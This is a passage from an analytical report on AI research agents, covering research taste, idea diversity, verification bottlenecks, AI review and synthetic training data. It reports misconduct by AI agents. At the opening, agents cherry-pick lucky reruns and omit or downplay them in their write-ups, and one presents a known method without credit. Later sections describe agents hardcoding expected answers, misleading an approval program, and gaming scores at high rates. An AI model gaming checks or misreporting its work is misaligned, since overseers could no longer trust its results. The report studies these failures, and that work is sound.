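Both agents reported better results than they had. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good because scores vary by chance. The best of ten such runs will typically beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Both agents recognised this in their transcripts. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Both also presented as new some methods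 that they had traced to earlier work in their own reasoning.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort, and their agents readily gave up attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. The goal may explain the difference. A repeat run that does better by luck raises a numerical score, but it does little to impress a reviewer looking for flaws in a paper.

Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, came out before Epoch finished. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The shadow evaluations showed the same early abandonment, but SDPO was already known to work. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

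Poor execution therefore explains part of the shortfall, so the 15% reflects more than taste. The standard was also high, because Epoch picked a published success that most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO would presumably fail to match too. Kirgis and colleagues didn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D, and the same limits may have held it back in Epoch's test. Owen and Bye add that models from a year ago would have scored far worse than recent ones.

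### A wider range of ideas

An agent with mediocre taste can improve its odds by trying ideas that differ. Suppose it has five ideas, each with a 20% chance of working. If they are so similar that they succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is still 20%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The average success rate is the same in both cases, but a project often needs only one success.

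Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, a study from Meta, looked for this effect in 11,000 attempts by agents at 75 machine-learning competitions. The attempts took 264,000 GPU-hours. For each agent, the researchers recorded which model designs it planned to use in its first five ideas for a task, and measured the variety with Shannon entropy:

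H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of ideas that use a given design. Five ideas with the same design give 0 bits, and five with different designs give 2.3. Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. Those built on the stronger models used 3.5 different designs in their first five ideas, on average, compared with 2.8 for those built on the weaker models.

This could be because better models both have more varied ideas and write better code, so Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested a single model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks. They removed the instructions that encouraged variety and told the agents to propose similar ideas. The share of tasks on which an agent tried at most two designs rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one harness and 8.4 in the other.

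The drop is good evidence that too little variety hurts. It is weaker evidence that more variety than usual would help, because the experiment only reduced variety. An instruction to stay close to earlier ideas is also especially harmful when the first idea is bad.

Running more agents may widen the range of ideas, but this is uncertain. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) reports that larger groups with more varied personas produced more diverse ideas, but only GPT-4 judged their quality. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes a simulated scientific community that scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system. It also cites another study in which three rounds of criticism and revision were often enough.

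The same narrowing can happen among people who use AI. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. If a company's researchers all consult the same model, their ideas could be better on average but less varied.

### Choosing from a longer list

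When a project has an automatic score, search can partly replace taste. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which agents outperformed two human researchers this way. But when each trial is expensive, agents need some way to sort ideas before testing them.

The sorting doesn't have to be very good to help. Suppose again that 2% of ideas would work, and that a judge approves 60% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. Then 3.9% of the approved ideas would work, nearly double the original share. Filling 100 experiments with approved ideas takes about 330 proposals instead of 100. The extra agents that were useless in the first example can now help by supplying those proposals, provided that the judge can tell good ideas from bad ones at all.

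Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, built judges of this kind and tested them on 20 machine-learning tasks taken from published papers. An agent had 24 hours on one GPU for each task. At every step it wrote 15 candidate changes to its program, and the judge compared them in a knockout tournament to pick the one to run. One version of the judge only read the code and the results so far, while another could also run five-minute pilot experiments. A score of 1 means the agent matched the best published result.

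| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| A judge that read code and past results | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| A judge that also ran short pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15, with only the chosen one's time counted | 0.748 | Not given |

With either judge, the agent reached the random chooser's final score in less than two thirds of the time, so better choices helped about as much as 55% to 60% more computing time. A run with a judge beat a run without one about 59% of the time, but the lower end of the uncertainty range was barely above 50%, so the evidence is only just strong enough to rule out chance.

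The last row of the table shows a limit on what selection can do: even with every candidate's result known in advance, the score rose only from 0.684 to 0.748. All 15 candidates came from the same model, and a judge can't select an idea that the model never proposes. The selection also considered only the next step, so a judge that considered later steps might do better.

Foster and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs, where guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better candidate in 65% to 67% of pairs. Combining their reasoning raised accuracy to 69%, while five minutes of pilot experiments raised it to 79% and four hours to 84%. Small tests are a less reliable guide to frontier models, so their advantage over combined reasoning may shrink where experiments cost the most.

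### Whether models can learn taste

Choosing between two versions of a program is easier than choosing between two research projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models choose between research projects. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a clear preference. Human researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all models were statistically close to guessing.

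Fable 5 scored only 48% with little reasoning effort, so more reasoning seems to help. It also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal answered it and too little to whether the project was good.

Training a model to have taste requires examples of good and bad choices, and the TASTE results show why these are hard to collect. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements that researchers were strongly confident in, and it rose to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in score. A model trained on the raw opinions would learn mostly noise. Training it on the filtered opinions would teach it what researchers agree on, which may not include the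 unusual ideas that matter most.

Citations are another possible source. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and examines whether models can predict which approaches will pay off. Citations are plentiful, but they also reflect how famous the authors are and how fashionable the topic is.

Training can already help models propose more original ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small, 8-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. It scored higher than the untrained model on measures of originality and citation in all 36 fields tested, and its proposals covered a wider range of research approaches. But originality can conflict with feasibility. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found that The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers, had some of the most feasible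 ideas in its comparison but, when running on GPT-5.4, the least original ones. Scores for originality and feasibility don't measure how often the ideas would succeed.

Experiment results would be the most direct data for training research taste, and AI companies produce them in large amounts. A human researcher learns from the experiments of one career, while Prime Intellect's two NanoGPT agents ran thousands in two weeks. A company could train every copy of its next model on the combined records of all its agents. The judges that Foster and colleagues built used models without any extra training, so such training might improve them. If it did, adding agents would have a further benefit, because they would produce more examples for all the agents to learn from.

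This argument applies best to small choices, where the result arrives within hours. It takes months, sometimes years, to learn whether a whole research direction was worth pursuing, and there are far fewer such choices to learn from. Taste learned from one generation of methods may also be a poor guide to the next. Agents need to learn from their records, not just have access to them. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept notes on a complex board game and played no better after 30 attempts.

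Taste may also improve as models become more capable. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with a small image-recognition model, in which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as how long to train, while Fable introduced new ideas. This is some evidence that taste improves with capability, but such contests are much easier than the shadow evaluations because trials are quick and cheap. OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly but still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research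 tasks*.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, treats taste separately from labour. In the model, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much progress it gets from each. *AI 2027* had already argued that limited hardware and long waits for results would lead to sharply diminishing returns unless experiments were better chosen.

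A rough calculation shows how much taste matters. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, for example with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited coding labour can at most double the number of experiments. The AI Futures Model puts the taste of the best human researchers at about 3.7 times that of a typical one. If typical researchers choose today's experiments, agents with the best researchers' taste could raise the pace of progress from 2 times today's to about 7.4 times on the same chips.

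That calculation assumes that a company's taste is the average across everyone who does research, so in a company of 1,000 researchers the best three count for about as much as 11 typical colleagues. They probably count for much more, since they can set the direction for the other 997. If so, the company already gets much of the benefit of their taste, and agents that only matched them would bring a gain of less than 3.7 times. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and agents could make better choices together than either would alone.

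The model bases its forecast of how fast AI taste will improve on how quickly AI has improved on various other measures. The TASTE results give some reason to doubt this approach, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at general agent tasks. But TASTE has only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Repeating the same research tests on successive models would give forecasters a more direct estimate. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run shadow evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat InnovationEval.

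## Checking what agents produce

Better taste raises the share of ideas that work, but a company still has to find out which ideas those are. An agent's result is of little use until a person, a program or another agent has confirmed that it is right. Depending on the kind of result, checking it can take almost no effort or more effort than the research itself.

A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, can confirm a proof quickly however long an agent took to find it. A test suite does something similar for software. When researchers train a language model, they also get its loss, a number for how badly it predicts text, with almost no extra computation. The loss varies by chance from run to run, so it needs to be interpreted with some care. According to *Prime Agent* (2026), confirming a record in the NanoGPT speedrun takes eight training runs with different random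 seeds, because the record has to hold on average across them.

Other checks take a lot of time and work. Someone may have to repeat an experiment on other models and data, and rule out more ordinary explanations, to learn whether a surprising finding is real. A company can learn whether a new model is better in practice only by letting people use it for a while, and they may disagree about it.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that "verification, not capability, sets the frontier" of self-improvement. It rates fields from 1 to 5 by how hard their results are to check, and counts the self-improvement loops built in each. Fields where checking is harder tend to have fewer loops, with a correlation of −0.75. That may only show where researchers chose to start, since they would try the fields with easy checking first.

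### What an imperfect check lets through

Suppose agents try 2,000 ideas and 1% of them work. A quick test passes 95% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. It therefore passes 19 of the 20 good ideas and 99 of the 1,980 bad ones. Of the 118 ideas that pass, only 19 are real, or 16%. In general,

share of passed ideas that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of all ideas that work, s is the share of good ideas that the test passes, and f is the share of bad ideas that it passes. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula.

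| Change | Ideas passed | Real ones | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 19 | 16% |
| Ten times as many agents | 1,180 | 190 | 16% |
| 2% of ideas work instead of 1% | 136 | 38 | 28% |
| The test passes every good idea | 119 | 20 | 17% |
| The test passes 1% of bad ideas instead of 5% | 39 | 19 | 49% |

Ten times as many agents produce ten times as many real results, but researchers have to separate those from the false ones. If checking each result takes a researcher a day, the work grows from 118 days to 1,180. A company that can spare only 118 days confirms about 19 real results with either number of agents. If its test let through fewer bad ideas, the same researchers could confirm more good ones.

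Retesting the ideas that passed also helps. A second test with the same error rates would take only 118 more checks and leave about 23 ideas, 18 of them real. This works only if the errors in the two tests are independent.

### Where an automatic score exists

Agents do very well when checking their work is quick and takes little effort. In Anthropic's training-code task, where Claude's speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, the timing and the correctness tests are automatic. Someone had to write the tests once, but Claude can then try hundreds of edits without anyone reading them.

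The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a similar loop, called autoresearch, for training a small language model. According to VentureBeat, an agent reads the training script, edits it to try a change such as a different learning rate, and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if it lowers the loss on text kept out of training, and otherwise undoes it. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%.

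Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. An agent that tries 700 changes and keeps whatever lowers the loss will probably keep some that lowered it only by chance. The agent hadn't used the larger model to choose the changes, so that model was a fairer test of whether they help. But Karpathy tested them as a group, so some of the 20 may do nothing.

Speed and loss are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried the same approach on bad behaviour in language models, which is vaguer. They chose ten behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train the behaviour out of a small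 open model. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result.

Chen and colleagues put much of their work into making a high score hard to achieve by accident. They used three to five benchmarks for each behaviour and measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed on each one. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these figures. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

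For all ten behaviours, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and almost always to simulated conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours and gave each researcher up to eight hours. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work, in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

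The approach needs an existing benchmark. Some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing a single idea would take days too. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Within capability research, agents will likewise improve the things that can be scored quickly sooner than the rest.

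### How scores fail

Agents that work towards a score sometimes raise it without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which ran Karpathy's loop on recordings of Quran recitation, adds to earlier evidence that coding agents write expected answers into a program when they can see the metric. Tests hidden from the agents expose this, because the stored answers don't fit them.

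In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the program that approved methods before they ran (some attempts did more than one). Only a lucky rerun reached the top three on a leaderboard. The rate is low, but it includes only cheating that the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

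One simple precaution is to measure every run from outside the code that agents can edit, as *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) does, because a training script could otherwise report a false score or running time. Agents may also come to game their scores less without being made to. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, describes a research agent called AIDE² that spent eight days rewriting its own program. On one set of tasks it hadn't practised on, its rate of gaming the score fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that. That rate is still far too high to trust the scores unchecked.

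Gaming can also spoil an outside evaluator's measurements. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR arrived at three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can count a gamed run as a success, count it as a failure, or leave it out. If a model solves four tasks honestly, games three and fails three, its success rate is 70%, 40% or 57% depending on that choice.

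Even scores earned without cheating stop being useful once models reach the top of a benchmark. Anthropic says this took two years on SWE-bench. It also says that scores on many benchmarks level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or unsolvable. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and an agent that raises a model's score to 97% has made it match some of the wrong answers.

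### Work done and work accepted

Software companies have more experience than AI researchers with output that grows faster than anyone can check it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

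Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase also occurred among developers who didn't use AI. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI produced a 1.46-fold increase, and they are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size because developers chose for themselves when to start using it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer grew about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer grew about 1.7-fold. Accepted work clearly grew much more slowly than AI use, though part of the extra spending probably came from developers who switched from another tool.

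The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times over the early-2025 level, and the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
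| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is good evidence that quality didn't collapse but weaker evidence that it held up. Code can be hard to maintain, or contain an undiscovered security flaw, without anyone reversing it. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain from AI was small and statistically uncertain.

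Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

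| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, while finished software rose 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which makes them strong complements. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 26% if human effort stayed the same.

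The number of new apps rose in several of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the extra apps weren't very good or users take time to find them, but the data can't show which.

Unlike a typical GitHub developer, an AI company can use an improvement to its training code the same day, without packaging a release or finding customers, and the study doesn't cover such internal software. The elasticity also reflects tools from 2022 to 2026, which mostly left reviewing to people. But AI research also has stages, from code to experiment to a result that someone trusts enough to put into the next model, and a 17-fold increase in the first stage is weak evidence of a large increase in the last.

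### The cost of testing every improvement

Checking takes computing as well as people's time. When agents improve other agents, automatic tests can use most of the computing. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures this for several methods that let an agent learn from its own work while the underlying model stays fixed. Some rewrite the agent's harness, and others add to its library of skills. The "tax" is the number of tokens a method spends on improving the agent rather than on doing the tasks.

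In three of the more elaborate methods, verification accounted for 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tax, which excludes the tokens spent on the tasks themselves. With the tasks included, verification took roughly 48% to 61% of all tokens. Verification uses so many tokens because every candidate version of the agent has to redo tasks the agent has already done. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest old versions of the agent, compared with 182 million to do all 89 of its assigned tasks.

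Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a much simpler one, in which the agent reviews its failures after every four tasks and revises a short page of notes, without testing whether the new notes are better. The simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of all three others in every setting and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. On a set of command-line tasks, for example, it reached 78.7% with 215 million tokens, while Meta-Harness reached 77.5% with 763 million. An agent that never changed reached 69.7% with 186 million.

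The difference between 78.7% and 77.5% is a single task out of 89, so the result shows a difference in token use but doesn't establish which method gives better agents. It also comes from only two models and short sequences of tasks. Meta-Harness spent about 578 million tokens on improvement in that setting, roughly three times as many as the tasks themselves used. But a company can reuse a better harness on far more than 89 tasks. If it used the harness for a thousand times as many tasks, the improvement would add about 0.3% to the tokens used on them. This overhead is a serious objection to agents that keep reworking themselves for small jobs, but a much weaker one to a large company improving a harness that thousands of agents share.

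Verification may also get faster. Huxiu describes a system called ELITE that reads the code of several modified agents and merges the compatible parts, instead of running test tasks to choose between them. Its score on a software benchmark rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two systems that do test their candidates scored slightly higher, at 86.7% and 88.3%, but ELITE took about a ninth of the first system's time and a third of the second's. The developers still needed the benchmark at the end to confirm that the merged agent was better.

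### Whether AI reviewers can keep up

A company could add reviewing agents as easily as it adds research agents. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects that AI will eventually both write and review academic papers, because people can't read as fast as AI writes. In the worked example, AI reviewers could handle the 1,180 cases that would overwhelm human researchers. This would work if the reviewers made few mistakes, or at least different mistakes from one another.

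There is decent evidence that AI reviewers catch real problems. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Engineers had already missed those bugs, though the figure doesn't account for false alarms. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials at two computer-science conferences in which 92.1% of participants found AI feedback helpful, and 35.4% of theory-paper authors discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Points raised only by AI reviewers were correct 81.8% of the time.

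AI reviewers also miss things. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people who had received or worked with AI reviews at the AI conference AAAI. About 54% found the reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Even correct criticism helps only if it leads to better work. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents responded to fifteen rounds of AI criticism mostly by adding caveats.

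The larger problem is that AI reviewers make similar criticisms. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of comments, but a panel of three AI reviewers found only about 46% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made. Suppose that half of the 99 bad ideas that passed the test in the worked example have a flaw that every copy of an AI reviewer overlooks. A second review would then leave about 70 ideas, of which 18 are real, and a third or a tenth review would hardly raise the proportion that are real. With independent reviewers, the second review would have left only 23 ideas.

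*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated AI safety research could make a company confident in a wrong conclusion even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Where nobody can easily tell good work from bad, the research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Errors in capability research should eventually be easier to notice, because a change that doesn't work will usually produce a disappointing model, but by then the company may have paid for a large training run.

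Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, think that unchecked output can do harm. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the measures they review, stayed constant or slowed. They compare speeding up the production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Scientists can read only so much, so when too many papers come out, they focus more on work that is already famous. Growth economists would attribute much of this history to ideas getting harder to find, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider that at best a partial explanation. An AI company has an advantage over science as a whole because it can test a claimed improvement by training a model.

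They do expect AI to help find errors, such as by reproducing published results automatically. Anthropic says that models' success rate on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can rerun a paper's analysis using its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Rerunning the code catches a reported number that the code doesn't produce, but it repeats any flaw in the experiment's design. Finding such a flaw usually takes a new experiment, which uses chips as well as a reviewer's time.

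## Training data

Results that pass a check can help train the next model, so more agents might produce more training data as well as more research, depending on the kind of data.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks in an RL environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. Companies also use expert demonstrations, which show how a skilled person does a job step by step, and records of what happened when models worked for real users.

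| Data | Whether more agents can make it |
|---|---|
| Human text for pretraining | No, though they can write text to add to it |
| Tasks with graders | Yes where a program can check the answer, otherwise mostly with experts' help |
| Expert demonstrations | Only for work that agents already do well |
| Records of real use | Only by doing real work for people who share the results |

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a company that wants its model to make better slides. A data vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint, and consultants and designers write a rubric for judging presentations. The model makes one slide deck after another and learns from the scores. For coding tasks, vendors buy companies' old code, give the model a version with a known bug, and test whether it finds the engineers' fix. Both kinds of task depend on human skill, even though nobody watches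 the training.

### When public text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. They expected models to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if companies trained them on much more text than is usual for a model's size. The forecast updated Epoch AI's 2022 forecast.

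Finding more text would not much delay the date when training sets use up the available stock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the largest training set is a tenth of the stock and triples every year. It would reach the whole stock in about 2.1 years, and doubling the stock would delay that by less than eight months.

The forecast period has begun, and the effect so far looks gradual. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson writes that limits on data quantity and quality already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. He thinks progress kept up in 2025 because new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for the shortage. In Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026), a product head at Scale AI, which supplies data to several large developers, says that more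 than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

### Training on what models write

Agents could write enough text to replace what is missing. If 300,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 300 trillion tokens in under eight months. But it is uncertain whether a model would learn anything from this text.

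In 2024, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed that careless training on model output causes "irreversible defects". Rare events disappear from the model's output and its behaviour narrows, which researchers call model collapse. For example, suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly. If the next model trains on 1,000 texts by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later model in the chain can learn about it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts, which can be lost in the same way.

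Later work found that the outcome depends heavily on whether model output replaces human text or adds to it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when each generation trains only on model output, and that accumulating real data in the training set can mitigate it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for a simple statistical model. With complete replacement, the minimum expected damage at first grows with the square of the number of generations, so doubling the generations causes about four times the damage. Keeping even 1% real data changes this growth pattern.

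Another theoretical result seems to point the other way. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. It often means that models get worse with each generation, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can collapse and still be better than its predecessor. A company that has used up the human text mainly needs to know whether adding synthetic data would improve its model.

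Checking synthetic data helps because the checker adds information the model didn't have. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites research in which training on synthetic data recovers the usual gains from scale if the data can be verified. It adds that the known remedies depend on the developer controlling the process, knowing which model wrote the data, or having correct labels. A company can arrange this for its own agents' output, but it has much less control over text from the web, where model-written pages are increasingly hard to tell from human ones.

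### Making data where answers can be checked

Mathematics and coding suit this approach best, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A typical process has five steps.

1. Agents write a large number of problems, or change existing ones to make new problems.
2. The current model attempts each problem many times.
3. A program checks every attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
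4. The company drops the problems that the model always or never solves, and keeps the verified solutions to the rest.
5. The model trains on those solutions, or on the scores of all the attempts, and the process starts again with harder problems.

The fourth step matters because reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, the comparison doesn't show which approach was better. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

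If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. Extra agents are useful even if they are identical, because the company needs only one solution to train on. Training can then turn an occasional success into a reliable one, but not for a problem that the model never solves.

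Choosing training problems well saves computing. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the system generates many more problems than it can label, picks those that target the current model's weaknesses, and has a strong labeller supply verified answers. It keeps all the verified data from earlier rounds. It trains each new model from the same base model rather than from the previous round's model, which should keep one bad round from damaging all the later ones.

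A flawed grader does more harm in training than in a single experiment, because the model learns to exploit the flaw. The people Barber and Denain spoke to said that the most important quality in an environment is resistance to this kind of exploitation. On coding tasks, for instance, a model can cheat by looking up a later version of the repository, which already contains the fix. Building a grader without such gaps takes many rounds of testing.

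Agents can help build environments too, but results so far are mixed. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often have AI write copies of websites that turn out too buggy to be useful. ChinaTalk expects that, as models improve, a developer might as well have GPT-6 Astra make slide-making environments instead of buying them. By then the frontier models would already be good at slides, so environments for skills that the best models still lack may be the last that agents take over building.

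### What companies pay for data

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. An investor's estimate of Anthropic's spending in Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* is much lower, at tens of millions of dollars a year under contracts signed in 2025, growing three to five times into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would be $450 million, less than half the sum discussed.

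Other 2026 figures cover data services more broadly. Mercor, which hires experts to train and test models, took in $614 million in the first half of the year, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of another report by The Information. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, and roughly two thirds went to the experts. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the six largest Chinese AI developers' spending with American data firms at about $500 million a year, but gives no separate figure for environments.

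Companies spend far more on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2026. Some of that compute is used to generate data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses of around 20%, which for OpenAI would be about $3.8 billion.

The cost of compute also limits how much a company would save if agents made tasks for free. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to buy, and Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 more on compute to train a model on it. If a task costs $1,000, getting it for free would cut the total from $3,400 to $2,400, or by 29%. The larger benefit would be a wider choice of tasks, if their quality didn't fall.

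### Long projects and skills nobody wrote down

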